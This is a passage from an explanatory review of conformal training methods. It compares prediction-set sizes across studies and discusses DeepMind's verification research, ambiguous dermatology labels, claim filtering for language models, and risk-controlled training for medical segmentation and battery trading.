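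Some of the largest gains came on Caltech-101, a dataset of object photographs, where the bilevel method reduced the average set size to 0.90 classes. This is about the lowest possible value at 90% coverage, because the 90% of sets that contain the true class must each have at least one class. At that size, nearly every set contains either the right class alone or nothing. Part of the reduction therefore comes from empty sets, which give the user no answer.

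Jia, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Training with Provably Controllable Learning Bounds*, train without smooth prediction sets. They found that on CIFAR100 the smooth set size stayed well above the real one throughout training. Their method multiplies each example's cross-entropy loss by the rank of its true class. Suppose the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.60, 0.32 and 0.08. The ordinary loss is 0.51 if the first class is correct and 2.53 if the third is. Rank weighting leaves the 0.51 unchanged and triples the 2.53 to 7.58. The hardest examples get the most weight, whereas conformal training largely ignores those that fall below the threshold.

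The theory behind rank weighting is weak. Average set size is at most the average rank of the true class plus K(1 − α + 1/(n+1)). With K = 100 classes and α = 0.1, the second term exceeds 90, while the sets in the experiments average about three classes. Jia and colleagues respond that this term is constant, so the rank is the only part that training can reduce. But lowering a bound that stays above 90 need not make sets of three classes any smaller.

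The experimental results are stronger evidence. Rank weighting gave smaller sets than conformal training in all twelve comparisons, and its sets were on average 21% smaller than those of the best competitor. If these results hold up, a simple change to cross-entropy can reduce set size more than simulating calibration on every batch does.

*Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (January 2026) keeps the smooth sets but learns a separate size penalty for each class. After each pass through the training data, the program measures average set sizes on validation examples, then raises the penalty for classes whose sets exceed the target size and lowers it for the others. The benefit was largest when some classes had few training examples. On an imbalanced version of CIFAR100 at α = 0.1, average set size was 8.30 with cross-entropy, 7.84 with conformal training, 4.21 with the bilevel method and 3.03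 with class-adaptive training.

The next table compares results on the standard CIFAR100 under THR. For the two 2025 papers, it gives the ResNet figures.

| Study | Test α | Cross-entropy | Conformal training | Study's best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues | 0.01 | 10.63 | 10.78 | 10.44 |
| Correia and colleagues | 0.01 | 19.70 | 32.80 | 14.61 |
| Shi and colleagues | 0.1 | 3.39 | 3.77 | 2.94 |
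| Jia and colleagues | 0.1 | 3.39 | 3.98 | 2.68 |
| *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* | 0.1 | 3.41 | 4.76 | 2.56 |

In every row, conformal training produces larger sets than cross-entropy, and a modified version produces smaller ones. But with DenseNet, another common architecture, both 2025 papers found smaller sets with conformal training (2.28 and 2.19 classes) than with cross-entropy (2.59).

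The size of the improvements is less certain, because each team ran the older methods itself. Shi and Jia worked on both 2025 papers, yet the two report different results for conformal training on Caltech-101 with DenseNet. One gives 4.10 classes, more than the roughly 3.5 for cross-entropy, and the other gives 3.13, which is fewer. Some baselines also look weak, which leaves more room for improvement. In the class-adaptive paper, cross-entropy averages 3.31 classes on CIFAR10 at α = 0.1, while Stutz and colleagues' network averaged only 1.64 at the stricter α of 0.05.

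### Choosing α before training

With ordinary conformal prediction, a user can choose α after training and change it later, but conformal training needs a value of α before training starts. The gains might disappear if the user then chooses a different value.

On EMNIST, Stutz and colleagues trained with the size loss at α = 0.01 and tested at lower values. Average set size fell from 4.10 to 3.37 at α = 0.005 and from 15.73 to 13.65 at α = 0.001, even though there was no gain at 0.01. Testing at a higher α than the one used in training is less favourable. Correia and colleagues also trained at 0.01, and training with their best bound beat cross-entropy on CIFAR100 by 26% at that value, 14% at 0.05 and 5% at 0.1. They point out that the task also becomes easier as α rises, which leaves less to gain.

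*CP-JDOT* (2026) applies a related method to networks that must adapt to a new kind of data. It trained them at α = 0.05, and its advantage persisted at other values of α but was slightly smaller, especially at 0.025. Rank weighting avoids this problem because its training loss doesn't depend on α.

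## How does the paper fit DeepMind's work, and where has the idea gone?

Before working on conformal training, Dvijotham spent several years at DeepMind on another kind of guarantee, proofs that small changes to an input cannot change a network's answer. After 2022, three of the paper's four authors applied conformal prediction to dermatology, and researchers elsewhere applied the training idea to language models and financial risk.

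### Robustness and verification at DeepMind

*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, a post on DeepMind's website by Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), defines a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with what a system is supposed to do. In their example, a classifier recognises a photograph as a sloth with over 99% confidence. After changes of at most 0.0078 to each pixel, it classifies the photograph as a race car, again with over 99% confidence.

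The researchers searched for the worst inputs instead of testing random ones. For agents that learn by trial and error, this found failures in minutes that random testing would have taken days to find or missed. But a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that no bug exists. Formal verification is an attempt to prove this by bounding the network's output over a whole set of inputs.

The simplest technique in the post is interval bound propagation. Suppose one input can vary between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3. A neuron that computes twice the first minus three times the second must then produce a value between −0.1 and 0.9. The program computes such ranges layer by layer through to the output. If the lowest possible score for "sloth" is above the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted change to the input can alter the answer.

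These ranges are often too wide, because the method ignores how the neurons' values are related. If two neurons both copy the input that varies between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always 0, but the interval method allows anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Dvijotham and others developed a tighter method in 2018. It treats verification as a search for the largest violation of the desired property, and uses duality from optimisation theory to calculate an upper limit on that violation. The method never certifies a false property, though it can fail to prove a true one.

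Kohli and colleagues also point out that a bound can be used in training if it is differentiable and quick to compute. Training networks through interval bounds reduced the error rate they could prove on MNIST and CIFAR10. Conformal training similarly puts the procedure behind a guarantee inside the training loop. However, conformal prediction guarantees coverage for any network, so training affects only the prediction sets, whereas verified training changes how much the researchers can prove.

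The post lists Kohli, Dvijotham, Jonathan Uesato, Sven Gowal, Chongli Qin, Robert Stanforth and Po-Sen Huang as members of the Robust and Verified Deep Learning group. Dvijotham co-founded the team, according to *Krishnamurthy Dvijotham (Dj)*, his profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Stutz, Cemgil and Doucet are not on the 2019 list. Stutz and colleagues give their affiliation only as DeepMind, except that Stutz also lists the Max Planck Institute for Informatics.

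The evidence for a move from robustness to uncertainty is the publication record. Stutz's doctoral research at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics was on adversarial robustness, according to the institute's *David Stutz (PhD Student)* page. Cemgil wrote a 2020 paper with Dvijotham, Gowal and Kohli, listed on ML Anthology's *Gowal, Sven* page. In 2021 Dvijotham and several colleagues who work on verification published *Make Sure You're Unsure*, which presents a framework for verifying probabilistic specifications and is listed on ML Anthology's *Stanforth, Robert* page. These papers show shared authors and interests, but they don't establish that conformal training was a project of Kohli's group.

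### Two kinds of guarantee

For a network f, an input x and a permitted change of size ε, a typical verification result is

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within ε of x.

This statement covers one network and one set of inputs. It holds for every input in that set and needs no assumption about how often those inputs occur. But it doesn't show that the network's answer is right, because a network that gives every photograph the same label would pass this test on every input.

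Conformal prediction guarantees that its prediction sets contain the right answer, but only on average over a population, and a fraction α of the sets may miss it. If an attacker alters the photographs, they are no longer exchangeable with the calibration data, so the guarantee no longer applies.

Another difference is that conformal calibration uses only the network's scores, so it works with a network of any size, while verification has to follow the calculation through every layer. In a talk abstract on Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Neural Network Verification* page, Dvijotham writes that it is still a challenge to find algorithms that are both scalable and able to prove properties whenever they are true.

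### When dermatologists disagree

Stutz and colleagues mention breast cancer screening and skin conditions as motives for conformal training, but they tested it only on standard benchmarks, not on medical data. Most photographs in CIFAR10, one of those benchmarks, have an obvious right answer. A patient's true condition is often unknown because finding it would require invasive and expensive tests, so researchers use the opinions of several doctors instead.

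They usually reduce these opinions to a single label by voting. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Roy and colleagues, 2023) shows that calibrating on such labels guarantees coverage of the winning label, but not of the other diagnoses that doctors consider plausible.

Suppose doctors' opinions about every patient give eczema a plausibility of 60%, psoriasis 30% and a third condition 10%, and the network outputs exactly these probabilities. The vote is always eczema, so every calibration score under THR is 0.60, and so is the threshold τ. Every prediction set then contains only eczema. Even if the user asked for 80% coverage, the set covers the vote 100% of the time but includes only 60% of the plausibility.

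The remedy, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, draws labels at random in proportion to their plausibility. In the example, about 10% of the calibration scores are now 0.10, 30% are 0.30 and 60% are 0.60. At α = 0.2, τ falls to 0.30, so the sets include psoriasis and cover 90% of the plausibility.

With one random label per patient, the usual 1 − α guarantee applies to labels drawn the same way. But the result depends on the draw, so the authors prefer to draw several labels per patient. Repeating patients breaks exchangeability, and the proved guarantee drops to 1 − 2α. The proof computes a p-value from each set of draws and averages them. The factor of 2 appears because the average is not itself a valid p-value, but twice the average is. Measured coverage stayed close to 1 − α. A third version sets aside some calibration data to estimate how the averaged p-values are distributed, and guarantees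 coverage of (1 − α)(1 − δ), where δ can be very small.

The main test used 1,949 cases, each with up to six photographs, and covered 419 possible skin conditions. Dermatologists had ranked the conditions they considered plausible for each case. A condition gets a weight of 1 from each dermatologist who ranked it first and 1/2 from each who ranked it second, and tied conditions share the weight. Its plausibility is the sum of its weights across dermatologists, divided by the total weight of all conditions in that case.

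With a coverage target of 73%, sets calibrated on the voted labels covered only 62% of the plausibility. Monte Carlo calibration with ten labels per case reached the target on average, but the average set size rose from 2.66 to 4.57 conditions. The larger sets reflect disagreement that voting had hidden, and ignoring that disagreement can be dangerous. In one example from Stutz and colleagues, the set calibrated on votes omitted melanoma, a skin cancer that some experts had listed.

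A target of 73% is low for medicine. The authors chose it to match the classifier, whose top three answers included the voted label in 72.6% of cases. With several labels per case, the proven guarantee at this target is only 46%. The guarantee also applies to the labels dermatologists would give, which may differ from the actual disease. The study changed how the classifier was calibrated, so it doesn't test whether conformal training would help dermatologists.

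A smaller experiment also tested robustness on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Calibrating for 90% coverage on the original images gave only slightly more than 80% coverage on randomly altered versions. Adding altered images to the calibration set raised coverage on such images significantly, but again made the prediction sets larger. This method protects against typical alterations on average, but not against the worst one an attacker could find.

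The dermatology setup also draws on *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, a 2023 study of how to evaluate medical AI when the right answer is uncertain. Its 20 authors include Kohli, Stutz, Cemgil and Doucet, so the two lines of research at DeepMind shared researchers, at least in medicine.

*Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Caprio, Stutz and colleagues, 2024) predicts a set of probability distributions over labels instead of a set of labels. With probability at least 1 − α, this set, called a credal region, contains the distribution derived from the experts' opinions. A small region around an even split between two labels means the experts would probably disagree, while a large region means the model's prediction of their opinions is uncertain. An ordinary prediction set could contain the same two labels in both cases.

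The user can still derive a list of labels from the region. Suppose the region runs from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and the labels on the list must have a total probability of at least 70%. An earlier method took the most probable labels under each distribution until they reached 70%, then combined the resulting lists, which here gives all three labels. Caprio and colleagues choose the smallest list that reaches 70% under every distribution, which here needs only the first two labels. Their lists are never longer than those of the earlier method.

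Stutz has continued to publish on conformal prediction, including a 2026 paper on infrequent classes listed on ML Anthology's *Stutz, David* page. Dvijotham founded an AI security research team at the software company ServiceNow, then returned to Google DeepMind, where he leads work on secure AI agents. According to MATS, his interests include formally specifying unsafe behaviour by such agents, which is close to his earlier verification research.

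### Filtering claims from language models

Conformal methods can also remove unreliable claims from a language model's answer. A program splits the answer into claims, gives each a risk score and deletes those above a threshold. Calibration sets the threshold so that, with probability at least 1 − α, every remaining claim is correct. Deleting the whole answer satisfies this guarantee, just as listing every class does in classification, so a method is useful only if it also keeps many of the true claims.

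Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, train the risk score through this procedure. They build on coherent factuality, a 2025 method that records which claims depend on which others and keeps a claim only if everything it depends on is also kept. The 2025 method scores a claim by how often it reappears when the model answers again. At α below 0.1, the method can delete up to 60% of true claims.

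The training loop is the same as in conformal training, except for an extra smooth step that handles dependencies between claims. This step combines a claim's membership with those of the claims it depends on, using a weighted geometric mean. With equal weights, a claim with a membership of 0.9 that depends on one with 0.1 gets 0.3. Another smooth function approximates the most permissive threshold that lets no false claim through. Training then maximises the number of true claims kept. After training, the original method with hard thresholds replaces the smooth version.

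The scorer is a logistic regression, a weighted sum of up to 30 features, such as a claim's position in the argument and its links to other claims. The researchers tested it on 202 competition mathematics problems (MATH) and 710 problems from FELM, a benchmark of factual accuracy. In the table, coverage is the share of answers in which every claim kept is correct.

| α | MATH: claims kept, original score | MATH: claims kept, trained score | MATH: coverage, trained score | FELM: share kept, original score | FELM: share kept, trained score |
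|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.73 | 1.76 | 96.55% | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| 0.05 | 1.44 | 2.31 | 95.55% | 41.5% | 46.3% |
| 0.06 | 1.74 | 3.56 | 94.14% | 49.2% | 48.1% |
| 0.08 | 2.31 | 3.69 | 94.14% | 61.3% | 52.7% |
| 0.10 | 3.33 | 5.99 | 89.64% | 68.9% | 71.2% |

The largest gain on MATH, 141%, is at α = 0.03, where measured coverage just missed the 97% target. Where the trained score met its target, the gains were between 60% and 105%. At α = 0.03, the trained score still kept fewer than two of an average 7.3 claims per problem, and at 0.02 or below it kept none. Only about 38 of the MATH problems contain an error, which leaves little data for strict calibration. On FELM, where arguments are shorter, the original score kept more claims than the trained one at α = 0.06, 0.07 and 0.08.

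Much of the gain at strict error rates comes from better features. One untrained feature measures how well connected a claim is to the others. Used alone as the score, it kept 1.60 claims at α = 0.03 and 2.16 at α = 0.05, close to the trained score's 1.76 and 2.31. Training helped more at α = 0.10, where the trained score kept 5.99 claims and the single feature kept 4.18. Hittesdorf and colleagues acknowledge that their way of labelling incoherent answers affects this feature, and that the trained score may do worse on arguments that are well structured but wrong.

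Some evidence still suggests that training through calibration matters. A standard classifier (XGBoost), trained on the same features to recognise correct claims, kept almost no claims when the allowed error rate was low.

### From missed labels to tail risk

A prediction set either contains the true class or misses it, but many errors vary in size. Stutz suggested the name "conformal risk training" for an extension to such errors on his blog, and Yeh and colleagues developed the method. It starts from conformal risk control, which adjusts a setting λ, such as the threshold for marking a pixel as a tumour. If L₁ to L_N are the calibration losses and B is the largest possible loss, the procedure chooses the highest λ for which

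(B + L₁(λ) + … + L_N(λ))/(N + 1) ≤ α.

When each loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this is ordinary conformal prediction.

An average can hide rare disasters. A trader who loses nothing on nine days and 10 units on the tenth has an average loss of only 1. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) measures the average loss in the worst cases, and for the worst 10% of days it is 10. To control the worst share 1 − δ of cases, Yeh and colleagues replace each loss L with

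t + max(0, L − t)/(1 − δ),

where t is a number chosen without using the calibration data. For any t, the average of this new loss is at least as large as the CVaR. Keeping the average below α therefore keeps the CVaR below α too.

They first applied the training method to average loss, using colonoscopy images in which a network marks growths called polyps. The user sets a limit of 1%, 5% or 10% on the share of polyp pixels that the network misses. With ordinary calibration, meeting the 1% limit meant wrongly marking as much as 80% of the healthy pixels. Fine-tuning the network through calibration reduced these false alarms by 23% to 42% on average, depending on the limit, while still controlling the misses.

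The tail-risk experiment used a battery to trade electricity. A network predicts prices for the next 24 hours, a program plans the trades, and λ scales them down to limit the CVaR of the losses. Training through this scaling step improved average performance, mainly profit, by 7.2% to 22.6% over calibrating an already trained network. Fine-tuning for profit alone and calibrating afterwards brought no improvement, so the gain came from including the risk limit in training.

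The battery guarantee depends on two assumptions that would be harder to defend in real trading. The researchers set B from the losses in the training and validation data, and a market shock could cause a loss larger than B. They also split the validation and test days at random, which makes them exchangeable, but an operator calibrates on past days and trades on future ones, when prices may behave differently.
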